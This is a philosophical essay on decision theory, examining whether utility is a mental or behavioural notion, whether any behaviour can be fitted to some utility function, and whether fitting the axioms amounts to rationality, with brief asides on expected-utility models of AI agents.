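In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper examines three interpretations of what "utility" could mean if people always maximise it. On the phenomenological interpretation, utility is a conscious state such as happiness, pleasure or the satisfaction of desire, and people pursue everything else as a means to it. Piper thinks this is wrong about ordinary motives, since someone may try to keep her integrity without expecting any gratification from it.

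The psychoanalytic interpretation adds unconscious desires to explain why some people knowingly make themselves miserable. On this view, a self-destructive act satisfies some desire the person is unaware of. But there are no firm limits on when a theorist may appeal to such desires, so the theorist can always find one that fits.

The behavioural interpretation avoids speculation about hidden states by looking only at what people do. In her chapter *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Piper argues that this interpretation faces the same problem, because concealing one's preferences can itself be a preference. Suppose a collector spends the morning haggling over a clock. She may want the clock, or she may want a vase and be hiding her interest so that the dealer won't raise its price. She maximises utility in either case, so her behaviour so far doesn't show which utility function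 she has. Her later choices may reveal it, but the observer has to judge when she has stopped pretending.

People can also make the same choices for different reasons when nobody is hiding anything. Two brothers might visit their father every Sunday, one because he enjoys their father's company and the other because he promised their mother that he would go. They turn down the same invitations and would pay the same fare, so an observer would give them the same utility function. A behaviourist can reply that preferences include the choices people would make in other circumstances. The second brother would stay at home if their mother released him from his promise, so on this view the brothers' preferences do differ. But an observer who didn't know about the promise would have no reason to look for that difference.

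Beck takes a similar case from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money to the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony believes nobody else will give and is sorry the fair won't take place. Vince hates Christmas fairs and would give nothing even if everyone else did. Tony's regret is evidence that he would contribute if he expected others to. A behaviourist can record this difference once the neighbours begin to give and Tony joins them, but will find it harder to explain why the regret was evidence beforehand.

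Dietrich and List conclude from such cases that there is a fact about which explanation is right, even when several fit the same choices. In their version of Sen's example, the guest takes the middle-sized of three apples and, when the largest is gone, the smaller of the remaining two. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, seeking the host's approval, or acting on a complicated preference about apples in company. These explanations could lead to different predictions about what the guest would say if asked or do at another party, so researchers can look for further evidence to decide between them.

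However, mentalism doesn't automatically distinguish between the brothers. If a preference is an overall judgement, as Hausman holds, both brothers judge it better to visit their father than to stay at home. They differ in the attitudes behind that judgement, but a utility function doesn't represent those attitudes on either reading.

### Thoma's case for leaving the mind out

Thoma bases her defence of behaviourism on the difference between everyday motives and the preferences in decision theory. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are in the kitchen each day. Her flatmate has a good explanation, which is that Thoma prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day.

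A model whose only outcomes are "coffee" and "tea" can't represent these choices, because she would have to prefer each drink to the other. She isn't indifferent between them, since on each day she would have chosen as she did even if that drink had been slightly less convenient. The outcomes therefore have to include the meeting and the caffeine. To cover other mornings, they may also have to include how much coffee is left, whether she is in a hurry and whether she wants to impress a tea drinker who is present.

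Thoma doubts that people have attitudes towards outcomes as detailed as "coffee on a quiet day" or "tea before a meeting". Someone who usually drinks coffee but has tea before a meeting may simply like coffee, and the meeting may remind her that she wants to stay calm. She need not have compared the two detailed outcomes beforehand. Her liking for coffee and her wish to stay calm explain what she drank, while a ranking of those outcomes explains little. Thoma thinks a decision model should describe the pattern of choices, from which an observer can then infer simpler attitudes. The model also doesn't have to specify whether a particular choice came from habit, impulse, obligation or careful calculation.

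Beck answers with functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role in producing behaviour and other mental states. Thoma's preference could be the whole mechanism that leads her to coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, even if she is aware of only part of it. Different mechanisms can play the same role, so functionalism is about as general as behaviourism. Beck adds that functionalism makes utility functions informative about causes, since they exclude any mechanism that couldn't produce the whole set of choices. An observer who has seen Thoma only on quiet mornings might always give coffee the higher utility. For Beck, this function fits the observed choices but is wrong about the mechanism. Thoma could also call it wrong, because her behaviourism covers the choices people would make as well as those they have made.

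### Causes and explanations

A behaviourist has more difficulty with the ordinary idea that people choose things because they prefer them. If preferring the vegetarian dish is nothing more than choosing it, then "I chose it because I prefer it" means "I chose it because I chose it". Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation need not give a cause. It can instead unify, here by showing that a single choice belongs to a wider pattern. Learning that a diner always orders the vegetarian dish makes tonight's order less surprising, but it doesn't tell us whether she cares about animals or dislikes the taste of meat.

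Dietrich and List argue for mentalism from scientific practice. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories require them, although nobody observes electrons directly. The best economic theories contain relations and functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs, and playing that role is a sign of being a mental state. Economists should therefore accept, at least provisionally, that these mental states are real, unless they have reason to doubt the theories themselves. The regular failures of expected utility theory are a reason to doubt that theory, but they don't help the behaviourist much, because the theory's more psychological rivals also contain such relations and functions. Thoma instead denies that the preferences in a decision model play the role that desires play in everyday explanations, and her coffee example gives this some support.

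### What each reading offers a theory of rationality

Mentalism doesn't always protect the theory from the charge that it counts mere regularity as rational. As Thoma points out, a functionalist such as Dietrich or List can find preferences in any agent, including a pigeon, whose choices a decision model captures well. A stricter mentalist requires the agent to have reached its preferences by conscious reasoning. This requirement excludes unthinking mechanisms, but also many unreflective human choices that are intentional and sensible.

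Completeness is easy to satisfy on the behaviourist reading, because an agent that has to choose always picks something. On Hausman's reading, completeness requires the agent to have compared all its options, which he calls a "remarkable intellectual achievement". The agent that can't rank the egg against the album hasn't made one of these comparisons.

If there is no gap between what people choose and what they prefer, nobody can choose against their preferences. To describe a smoker who lights a cigarette despite preferring not to, a behaviourist has to find another choice that conflicts with lighting it. A mentalist can say that the smoker prefers to stop and fails to act on that preference. Not every mentalist can say this, because Hausman treats preferences as overall judgements, which leave little or no room for choosing against them.

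Okasha argues that the mentalist reading is better for describing how people choose, but that a theory of how they ought to choose needs the behaviourist one. The second claim is plausible in the case of the coffee drinker, whose indifference between tea and a 60% chance of coffee gave tea a utility of 0.6. Suppose utility is instead a real strength of desire, and the drinker wants tea only 0.3 times as strongly as coffee. Then the drinker doesn't maximise the average strength of satisfied desire, because the gamble averages 0.6 and the tea only 0.3. But the drinker may still obey all four axioms. A mentalist who thinks the drinker's indifference is a mistake needs a further argument for averaging strengths of desire, since neither the theorem nor the money pumps provide one. On the behaviourist reading the problem doesn't arise, because utility doesn't measure strength of desire.

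Even so, an adviser can't work from choices alone. If Sen's dinner guest asked for advice, an adviser who had seen only her two choices would tell her either to take the last apple or to refuse an apple when there were two.

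## The objection that every behaviour maximises some utility function

A dinner guest who declines the last apple but takes one when there are two seems to choose inconsistently. The choices become consistent if an observer counts taking the last apple and taking one of two apples as different options. An observer with enough freedom to redescribe options in this way can find a utility function for any behaviour. According to the emptiness objection, the model is therefore compatible with anything an agent might do. If that is right, the model can't explain why an agent did one thing and not another, and nobody could fail to follow the advice to maximise expected utility.

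### A utility function for any policy

The construction starts from a policy, which is a rule that gives the agent's next action after any sequence of observations and actions. The outcomes are whole histories, meaning everything the agent observes and does from beginning to end. For a policy π, let

u(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is the one π gives at that point, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

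An agent that follows π produces only histories with a utility of 1, whatever it observes, so its expected utility is 1 and no other policy can do better. The expected utility of any other policy is the probability that its actions always match those of π.

Suppose a device monitors a lamp that turns red with 30% probability and green otherwise. The device then either presses a button or does nothing.

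| History | Utility fitted to pressing only on red | Utility fitted to pressing only on green |
|---|---|---|
| Red, press | 1 | 0 |
| Red, no press | 0 | 1 |
| Green, press | 0 | 1 |
| Green, no press | 1 | 0 |

With the utilities in the middle column, pressing only on red has an expected utility of 1, never pressing has 0.7, always pressing has 0.3, and pressing only on green has 0. The last column reverses this order. Nothing about the lamp or the button gives a reason to prefer either column, so the observer chooses one after seeing what the device does.

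*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) contains a proof of the same kind for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward at each step. Given any policy, the proof assigns a reward of 0 to every action the policy sometimes takes in a given state and −1 to every other action. The policy is never penalised, so it is optimal. If it always takes the same action in the same state, it is also the only optimal policy. If it tosses a coin between left and right in some state, a policy that always goes left there does equally well.

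The AI researcher Rohin Shah applied the construction to a robot that only twitches. This robot isn't trying to twitch as much as possible, and it would do nothing to protect its power supply. If it breaks down, the fitted utility function assigns 1 to the history in which the robot stopped at that moment. Shah concluded that an AI system could count as an expected-utility maximiser without being goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a forum reply to Shah, accepts the construction and extends it to every object in the universe, because each object maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever it brings about.

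This is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which concerns preferences among all lotteries over a fixed set of outcomes. The Allais choices violate independence because the same sums of money appear in both pairs of lotteries. When outcomes are whole histories, an agent never faces the same outcome in two successive choices, because every possible outcome of the second choice includes the first choice. The axioms still restrict how an agent may rank lotteries over histories, but no sequence of actual choices could show that the agent had violated them.

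### How a cycle disappears

Even the job candidate who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A, and who seemed clearly incoherent, maximises a utility function if we describe the outcomes finely enough. We can treat "B when offered against C" as a different outcome from "B when offered against A", and likewise for the other contracts. This gives six outcomes, and each of his three choices is between a different pair. We can then assign a utility of 1 to the outcome he takes from each pair and 0 to the one he leaves. His choices no longer violate transitivity, because it only restricts choices that share an outcome.

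He still ends up with his original contract and three dollars less. Whether that is a loss depends on whether he cares only about what he holds at the end. AI Impacts, a research group, compares this to an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a passenger who flew away on holiday and then home again. She paid to end up where she started, but she isn't worried, because she wanted the trip. The twitching robot, or the candidate, might likewise care about the whole history.

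An observer can also remove the cycle without redescribing anything, by supposing that the candidate changed his mind between offers. Davidson pointed out that the theory restricts an agent's dispositions only at a single time. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper concludes that a charitable interpreter can treat every apparent violation as a change of preference. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes said they would reconsider their verdict on someone whose choices form a cycle if they learned that he had changed his mind, but Piper sees nothing in the choices themselves from which they could learn this.

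### Payoffs and utility

Economists encountered this problem long before it was raised about robots. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, distinguishes the claim that people maximise payoffs from the claim that they maximise utility. A payoff is an explicit reward, usually money, whose expected worth is known to the players and the experimenter. Experiments have refuted the claim about payoffs. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. In practice, responders often reject positive offers, proposers often offer more than the minimum, and the way people play varies between cultures.

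All these results are consistent with the claim that every behaviour maximises some utility function. A responder who turns down a low offer may value fairness more than the money. Someone who takes $10 instead of a 2% chance of $1,000, which is worth $20 on average, may dislike risk. If an experiment shows a preference cycle, a defender can say that the timing, substance or context of an option changed slightly between choices. Hodgson writes utility as U = f(X, E), where X is what the person consumes and E is the surrounding circumstances. E is never the same twice, so an apparent inconsistency can never show that f has changed.

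The claim also applies to other organisms. Experimenters have found that rats have downward-sloping demand curves, and the economist Gordon Tullock proposed treating organisms from bacteria to bears as if they had the kind of utility function that textbooks give to consumers. Thoma considers this breadth a strength, but Hodgson thinks it makes the theory useless for explaining human behaviour, because an explanation has to identify a cause, and a function that fits every organism doesn't identify one.

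Hodgson adds that utility maximisation is unfalsifiable but not true by definition, since people might maximise nothing. This is right if utility is a hidden quantity in the mind. But if having a utility function only means behaving in a way that some function fits, and the observer may describe outcomes freely, then it is a mathematical truth that people maximise utility.

Hodgson also compares his argument to the Duhem–Quine thesis, which says that scientists can never test a hypothesis without relying on other assumptions. That applies to physics too, so needing extra assumptions isn't a fault in itself, but something must support them apart from the need to save the theory. In one of his examples, a diner prefers steak on one visit to a restaurant and fish on the next. If she saw a television report about mad cow disease between the two visits, we can ask her about it or see whether she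 has also stopped buying beef. We have nothing to check if the only difference a defender of utility maximisation can point to is that the second visit came later.

### Piper's dilemma

In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Piper argues that the principle "If a rational agent acts, she maximizes utility" is either empty or inconsistent unless the theorist limits what people may want for its own sake. Without such limits, the theorist can always name some end that any behaviour serves. Limits give the principle content, but it then no longer covers everything people do.

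Piper's character Reginald is a mole in a local bureaucracy who wants to obstruct it with useless paperwork. He would be better at persuading his superiors to approve more forms if he rehearsed his arguments, but rehearsing bores him, so he relies on his wits. An efficiency expert might insist that Reginald has still been efficient, because he has achieved the end of relying on his wits. In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Piper replies that this confuses two kinds of end. More paperwork would be an effect of his arguments, which can be a good or bad way to bring it about. Relying on his wits is only another description of what he is doing, so he can't do it inefficiently. The robot's utility function has the same flaw, because it rewards the robot for twitching when twitching is all the robot does.

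A more careful version of the principle requires people to rank all their ends and act on the ranking. Piper's character Sylvester ranks being a dentist, being a poet and making a lot of money, and decides that he would be happier overall as a rich dentist. But he finds himself writing poems, attending readings and publishing a little magazine while his practice suffers. He knows he is giving up happiness, and he already regrets the dental work and cruises he will miss.

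A defender of the principle could say that Sylvester must have changed his priorities, so that poetry now comes first. But if every action showed that the agent had rearranged his priorities to match it, nobody could ever act against them. The defender could also deny that writing poetry is a genuine action of Sylvester's, which Piper finds absurd. If Sylvester has failed to maximise utility, the principle has content, but it implies that he is irrational. Piper disagrees, arguing in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that an end can rank low and still matter enough, because of what it is, for a person to pursue it rationally. A defender who replies that whatever moves a person must rank highest is assuming the point in dispute.

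The case is convincing against the view that rational people always maximise their happiness, but less convincing against Hausman, who treats a preference as an overall judgement. If Sylvester thinks it better, all things considered, to write poetry, he is acting on his preference and giving up only happiness, but if he thinks it better to fill teeth, he is acting against his preference. His earlier decision and his regret are evidence, apart from the poems themselves, of which is true, so the principle is empty only for someone who ignores such evidence.

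Piper's argument that the principle of utility maximisation is inconsistent assumes that the principle has content and governs everything a rational agent does. Maximising utility would then outrank every other end, and the agent may never sacrifice it. But in this model, one end outranks another only if the agent would lose more by giving it up, and that comparison makes sense only if the agent could give it up. Maximising utility would therefore have to be both open to comparison with other ends and exempt from it. An agent also could not justify adopting this end, because the only justification the model allows is that adopting it maximises utility.

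This argument works against people who regard maximisation as a goal, but Hausman denies that utility is something people seek. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* also allows that an outside observer might use the principle as a standard for judging actions. The charge of emptiness is the only objection that remains against that use. Piper proposes restricting the principle, but she doesn't say which ends to exclude, and she accepts that the model may suit investments, lottery tickets and insurance.

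### Deciding which differences count

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed limiting redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks refusing a climb is cowardly.

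If it is reasonable to mind being a coward, staying at home when Maurice could have gone to Rome is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have climbed, so his preferences don't form a cycle. Otherwise the two are the same outcome, and he is irrational. Transitivity then rules out some preferences, but only after someone has judged what is worth caring about. That is hard to accept for anyone who agrees with Hausman that preferring mouse droppings to carrots breaks no rule by itself. Maurice's choices can't settle the matter either, because nobody could offer him a choice between the two ways of staying at home.

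Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine redescription in Sen's cases, in the Allais choices and in Ellsberg's paradox, where people avoid bets with unknown odds. The Allais choices show how little redescription is needed. Many people prefer the sure $1 million (P) to the gamble with a 1% chance of nothing (Q), but prefer a 10% chance of $5 million (S) to an 11% chance of $1 million (R). Suppose that getting nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of 1.2, but getting nothing after turning down a sure million has a utility of −2. Then

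EU(P) = 1 and EU(Q) = 0.01 × (−2) + 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 = 0.99,

EU(R) = 0.11 and EU(S) = 0.12.

Both popular choices now maximise expected utility. Under Broome's rule, this defence succeeds only if it is reasonable to want to avoid the disappointment. Psychologists could find out whether people feel this disappointment, but not whether it should guide their choices.

### Limiting what utility can depend on

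Another reply is to let the utility function depend only on which contract the candidate holds and how much money he has. No such function fits his cycle, because A would need a higher utility than B, B than C, and C than A.

The restriction has to be quite strong, because even rewards that depend only on the current state and action can make any single policy optimal, as the proof in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* shows. However, such rewards can't make every set of policies exactly the optimal set. Suppose a robot patrols two rooms, and its owner is equally happy for it to turn left in both or right in both, but doesn't want it to mix the two. If turning left and turning right are both optimal in each room, then a mixed patrol is also optimal. So no reward function of this kind makes only the two acceptable patrols optimal, although a function over whole histories easily could.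 *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that, in general, any combination of optimal choices in different states is itself optimal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives a way to determine when no suitable reward function exists.

Utility maximisation can rule out an individual policy only if the utility function depends on the resulting state of the world and not on the actions themselves. The theorist must also exclude a function that assigns every state the same utility, because it makes every policy optimal. The description of a state can't include a record of past actions either, because a function could then assign the highest utility to whatever the agent did.

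These limits are reasonable for a firm that cares only about its profits. They are harder to defend as requirements of rationality, because people often care about how things come about. The brother who visits his father because of a promise and the traveller who enjoys her holiday both care about more than the final state. When modelling people who violate the usual axioms, the philosopher Schwarz would still prefer to keep the expected-utility rule and constrain the utility function, rather than define utility over material goods alone and change the rule, as Buchak does. Schwarz allows that Buchak's approach may be more convenient for some purposes.

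### Simplicity

A theorist could instead allow any utility function but use one only where it makes behaviour easier to describe or predict. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* compares two computer programs that predict the twitching robot. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement and picks the one with the highest utility. The second program is longer and predicts no better, so the utility function is useless. For most observers of a chess program, a utility function is useful, because asking what move would help the program win is much quicker than working through its code by hand.

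This distinguishes the robot from the chess program without any judgement about what is worth wanting. However, the result depends on the observer. Shah replied that many people without technical training find it easiest to treat a laptop as if it had goals, and that this is no reason for them to fear it will take over the world. Comparing program lengths removes the observer's abilities from the test, but the lengths depend on the programming language. Changing the language can alter the comparison only by a limited amount, whatever the system, but that could be enough to reverse the result for something as simple as a twitching robot. Researchers have developed numerical measures of fit from similar ideas.

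### Predicting new choices

The trivial function can't predict anything until someone has specified the robot's policy, and then it only repeats the policy. An ordinary utility function can predict more. For example, the coffee drinker's utility of 0.6 for tea lets us predict that the drinker will choose tea over a 50% chance of coffee. If the drinker takes the gamble, either the function was wrong or something has changed.

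The gamble counts as a failed prediction only if we assume that the drinker's tastes are stable and that tea today is the same outcome as tea yesterday. Tversky acknowledged that without replication, one can always blame an intransitive cycle on a change of taste between choices. Replication makes that explanation less plausible. If the job candidate goes round his cycle ten times, whatever order the offers come in, his tastes would have to change each time to suit the next offer. A stable disposition to choose in a circle is much more likely. An observer could still count each offer as a new outcome, but would then have no basis for predicting the next choice.

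This test gives the model content without anyone having to judge which ends are reasonable. It requires only that tastes and circumstances stay similar enough for earlier choices to predict later ones. But a vending machine that always releases the same drink when someone presses the same button would pass the test more reliably than most people.

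## The objection that rationality is reduced to predictability

A vending machine that always releases the same drink is easy to predict, but nobody would call it rational. Critics of the utility-maximising model say that it gives no good reason to withhold the word. Their argument runs as follows:

1. According to the model, an agent is rational if its choices fit a certain pattern.
2. A mechanism that deliberates about nothing can fit the pattern.
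3. Rational agency requires something that such a mechanism lacks.
4. Fitting the pattern is therefore not enough for rationality.

Unlike someone who makes the emptiness objection, someone who makes this one can accept that some behaviour doesn't fit the pattern that the axioms describe. The crude version of the objection is that decision theorists treat "rational" as another word for "predictable". The careful version is that they treat fitting this particular pattern as sufficient for rationality.

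### What the critics say

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, describes an approach he calls definitional egoism. An economist reads a person's preferences off her choices and then defines her utility as a number that represents them. As long as she is consistent, she will appear to maximise her own utility, whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a political militant. Sen notes that this approach is sometimes called rational choice and "involves nothing other than internal consistency". He still credits the consistency requirement with "surprising cutting power", because economists can derive general facts about demand from it. But a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, and the chooser's own welfare may be only one of them.

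*Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog post about the paper, quotes the passage that gives the paper its title. Sen says economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, sum up what he thinks he should do and describe what he actually does. Sen says that someone who has no use for the distinctions between these things may always choose consistently, but "must be a bit of a fool".

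Osmani's *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains one of Sen's distinctions, between sympathy and commitment. Suppose a woman takes soup to a hungry neighbour. If his hunger distresses her and she feels better once he has eaten, she acts from sympathy, and her own welfare is still her goal. If she would be just as content staying at home but thinks she ought to go, she acts from commitment. A single ordering that ranks taking the soup above staying at home fits both cases.

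Sen's fool is a person with too few concepts, while the agent the economist James Buchanan described is closer to a machine. According to Econlib's *A Liberty Classics Book Review of What Should Economists Do?*, Buchanan thought that a science of choice assumes people know what they want and so reduces choice to "purely mechanical" behaviour. Another reviewer, Matthew Kibbe, quotes him as distinguishing creative choice from reactive behaviour, "an animal-like response to a change in the external environment" that a scientist might have predicted. George Shackle, an economist who wrote about uncertainty, had complained in *Decision, Order and Time in Human Affairs* (1961) that economic man merely obeys reason and so has nothing to choose. Both men were writing about what counts as choice, and neither claimed that economists define rationality as predictability.

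Piper argues that an agent can select things in a regular pattern without preferring any of them. She also argues that efficiency is only one value, not the whole of rational action, as the model implies.

### Testing the crude version

The job candidate with cyclic preferences is predictable but not rational. After he has gone round his cycle ten times, the department head knows which contract he will pay for next. The money pump works because he is predictable. Decision theorists regard him as a clear example of irrationality, so they can't think predictability is enough for rationality.

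Sen gives another example in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), of a person who always does the opposite of what would achieve her aims. If she wants to be warm, she picks the coldest room. Let v measure how well each outcome serves her aims. She always chooses the lottery with the lowest expected v, which is the one with the highest expected −v. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, anyone who chooses this way obeys all four axioms. Sen thinks that her consistency might astonish an observer but that she could hardly count as rational.

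This example also counts against the careful version's target, because her choices fit the axioms perfectly. She shivers, complains and asks why she never gets a warm room. A behaviourist could still say that she prefers the cold, but only by counting her choices between rooms and ignoring everything else she does. An observer who takes the rest into account is no longer judging her by whether her choices fit the axioms.

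An agent can also be rational and hard to predict. In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ann wins $1 from Ben if the sides match and loses $1 to him if they differ. If she shows heads with probability p and Ben always shows tails, her average result per round is

p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 2p.

If she shows heads 60% of the time and Ben notices, he can win an average of 20 cents a round from her. She breaks even on average, whatever he does, only if she shows heads with probability 1/2. So against an opponent who looks for patterns, she has good reason to toss her coin and show whatever comes up. But the theory doesn't always require this. If she expects Ben to show either side with equal probability, heads, tails and a toss all have an expected value of zero.

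Chess moves can be hard to predict even when neither player randomises. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky considers a game between the former world champion Garry Kasparov and a grandmaster who is not a contender for the world title. A spectator who plays far worse than either can't reliably predict Kasparov's moves, since anyone who could would be able to play as well as he does. But the spectator can predict that Kasparov will win. A device that picked legal moves at random would be just as hard to predict move by move, but it would lose.

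The crude version can't be rescued by claiming that rational agents are predictable in their results, even if not in their actions. Predictable results aren't sufficient for rationality, because a marble dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom whichever way it rolls. They aren't necessary either, because a careful investor can still lose everything.

A predictable choice can still be a real one, though Buchanan's contrast might suggest otherwise. We can be almost certain that an honest cashier won't empty the till tonight, because we know what she thinks of stealing. Buchanan's contrast is more plausible for people who are still working out what they want. Econlib's *Cost and the Agony of Choice*, a commentary on his work, contrasts the automaton of predictive theory with people who can regret, learn and improve, but still regards the theory as a useful preliminary.

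Some people recommend utility functions for the sake of predictability. The forum post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* calls them a bad model for people but a good one for designing an AI, because designers want an AI to be predictable and have stable preferences. This is advice about how to design an AI, and it doesn't imply that a predictable system is rational.

### Thermostats and wasps

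A thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below 19°C and off when it rises above 21°C. We can describe it as preferring temperatures closer to 20°C, and this ranking is complete and transitive. But the model also covers lotteries, such as an even chance of 20°C or 14°C. Let d be the distance from 20°C. If utility is −d, a certain 18°C has a utility of −2 and the lottery has an expected utility of −3, so the certain option is better. If utility is −√d, the figures are about −1.41 and −1.22, so the lottery is better. Both functions put temperatures in the same order, and the thermostat's behaviour gives us no reason to choose one over the other.

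A defender of the model can therefore say that the thermostat fits only a small part of the pattern, but an engineer could build a controller that fits the rest. Suppose it receives a probabilistic weather forecast, works out the average distance from 20°C under each heating schedule and picks the schedule with the smallest. Its choices then satisfy all four axioms for lotteries over temperatures. The controller need not calculate anything, because the engineer could store the right schedule for every possible forecast in a table. It would still understand nothing about warmth, so a mechanism that weighs no reasons can fit the pattern, at least in a narrow domain.

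One could call the controller rational within that domain. But if someone sets it to 35°C by mistake, it will pursue 35°C just as consistently, and it can't consider whether that temperature is sensible. A review of Sen's *Rationality and Freedom* in the New York Review of Books describes his example of a man cutting off his toes with a blunt knife. If he wants to be rid of his toes, an economist who equates rationality with consistency can only suggest a sharper knife. We call the man irrational because he could reconsider his aim and has failed to. The controller can't reconsider anything, so it seems wrong to call it either rational or irrational.

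Piper raises a similar problem in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* with a character named Wallace, who selects among three things in pairs. He remembers how each pair relates to the remaining option, but has no concept of one thing ranking above another. Piper says that if he never forms this concept, he can't be said to prefer anything. She adds that he could form it only if his selections were already fairly consistent, because a single choice of F over G would not be enough to teach it to him. On this account, regularity helps make rational preference possible but is not the same as rational preference. Requiring the concept may exclude infants and pigeons from having preferences, though researchers often explain their choices by what they want.

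Insects are harder to classify than thermostats. A female digger wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect and comes out to drag it inside. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she pulls it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported repeating this about forty times with the same wasp. The philosopher Daniel Dennett helped make the wasp a famous example of behaviour that looks thoughtful but isn't. In 2013 Fred Keijzer reviewed the observations behind the story and found that the results had always been mixed and that wasps did not usually repeat the routine endlessly.

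Even as people usually tell it, the wasp story doesn't show that the right pattern of behaviour is insufficient for rationality. The repeated inspections waste the wasp's time and do nothing for her young, so her behaviour stops fitting the pattern as soon as someone interferes. A defender of the model can say that she seems rational only to observers who have seen too little of her. The careful version of the objection needs an example of a mechanism whose behaviour would still fit the pattern in unusual conditions.

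### Adding deliberation to the model

If the objection is that the mechanism doesn't deliberate, perhaps the model should include deliberation. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* quotes the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who complained in 1995 that theories based on expected utility "offer no serious account of the deliberation process". These theories don't explain why people hesitate, or how the time people take to choose relates to what they choose.

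The post describes decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993 to fill this gap. Suppose option A yields 200 units of utility if it rains and −200 if it doesn't, while option B yields −500 if it rains and 500 if it doesn't. If the chance of rain is 60%, A has an expected utility of 40 and B has −100, so an expected-utility maximiser always picks A. In decision field theory, the chooser's attention moves back and forth between rain and dry weather. Whenever it rests on dry weather, support for B grows. The chooser acts when support for one option reaches a threshold. A low threshold gives a quick decision, which is more likely to favour the status quo, while a high one gives the better option more time to gain support.

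This is a more detailed theory of how people decide, and it predicts things that expected utility theory doesn't cover, such as how long they take. But a simple circuit could also shift between two inputs and stop at a threshold, so deliberation in this sense doesn't make the agent any less mechanical. If rational agents have something the heating controller lacks, it must be more than a process between the situation and the choice.

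### Keeping silent out of dignity

Ruby, another of Piper's characters, doesn't answer insults with insults. In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Piper says that Ruby wants to behave with dignity and that holding back is also the most natural and comfortable way for her to act. Ruby values the action apart from anything she intends to bring about. Piper uses the case against the ideal of utility maximisation, under which, in her view, an action is of interest only for its usefulness to some further end.

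A defender of that ideal might mention a woman who takes up swimming for her health and comes to enjoy it for its own sake. Piper replies that on the maximising view, even this enjoyment is either a benefit she gets from swimming or irrelevant to the theory. The defender might also say that all actions serve ends, since we describe them by their ends. But as *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* points out, when someone raises her arm just to raise it, the end is the movement itself, not a further result.

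Ruby's case is a good objection to the view that people act only for the sake of consequences, but it doesn't refute expected utility theory, which can count how she acts as part of the outcome. As Osmani explains, Sen himself recommends ranking "comprehensive outcomes", which include the process of choice. Ruby would then rank keeping quiet with dignity above having the last word, and her choices could obey all the axioms.

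But the case supports the careful version of the objection. An answering machine also records insults without returning them, and more reliably than Ruby does. Another person might keep quiet because she is afraid. Ruby's silence is dignified because she could answer back and has a reason not to. If rational action were only a matter of fitting the pattern, this reason would make no difference to whether her silence was rational.

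### Efficiency as one value among others

In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper argues that the maximising model recommends a value, efficiency, which she calls "a fully contingent value an agent may rationally choose to reject". Many people think the model is neutral about values because it only requires agents to pursue whatever they value efficiently. Piper compares it with Kant's moral theory, which openly recommends values such as autonomy, trustworthiness and beneficence. In her view, efficiency competes with these values. A manager who could save time by misleading a customer has to choose between efficiency and trustworthiness, and the more efficient option isn't necessarily the more rational one.

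Piper says that defining rational action by efficiency requires agents to use as few resources as possible for the number and importance of the ends they achieve. Suppose someone writes her thank-you notes by hand, although printed cards would please her guests just as much. She has spent more time than she needed to, but that hardly makes her irrational.

The word "efficient" becomes empty if we reply that the letter writer is just being efficient at writing by hand, as the efficiency expert said of Reginald and his wits. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* points out that, on that view, people act efficiently whenever they do what they intend.

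This argument works against anyone who thinks that reason requires people to save time and effort. It is weaker against the axioms, because a utility function can rank handwritten notes above printed ones, all things considered. Money-pump arguments are directed against agents who end up worse off by their own ranking, and the letter writer doesn't. If she thought the printed cards better in every respect and still wrote by hand, she would be much harder to defend as rational. So Piper shows that an agent may rationally reject efficiency, but not that it may rationally reject coherence.

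Her argument also suggests that the letter writer, unlike the heating controller, can ask whether saving time matters on this occasion. The controller saves fuel only if someone has built it to, and it can't decide that something else matters more.

### Dennett's defence of prediction

Dennett's theory of mind most directly answers the claim that agency requires more than the right pattern. He distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as its maker intended, as we do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we work out what beliefs and desires the thing ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act rationally on them. Most people have to use the intentional stance to play against a chess computer.

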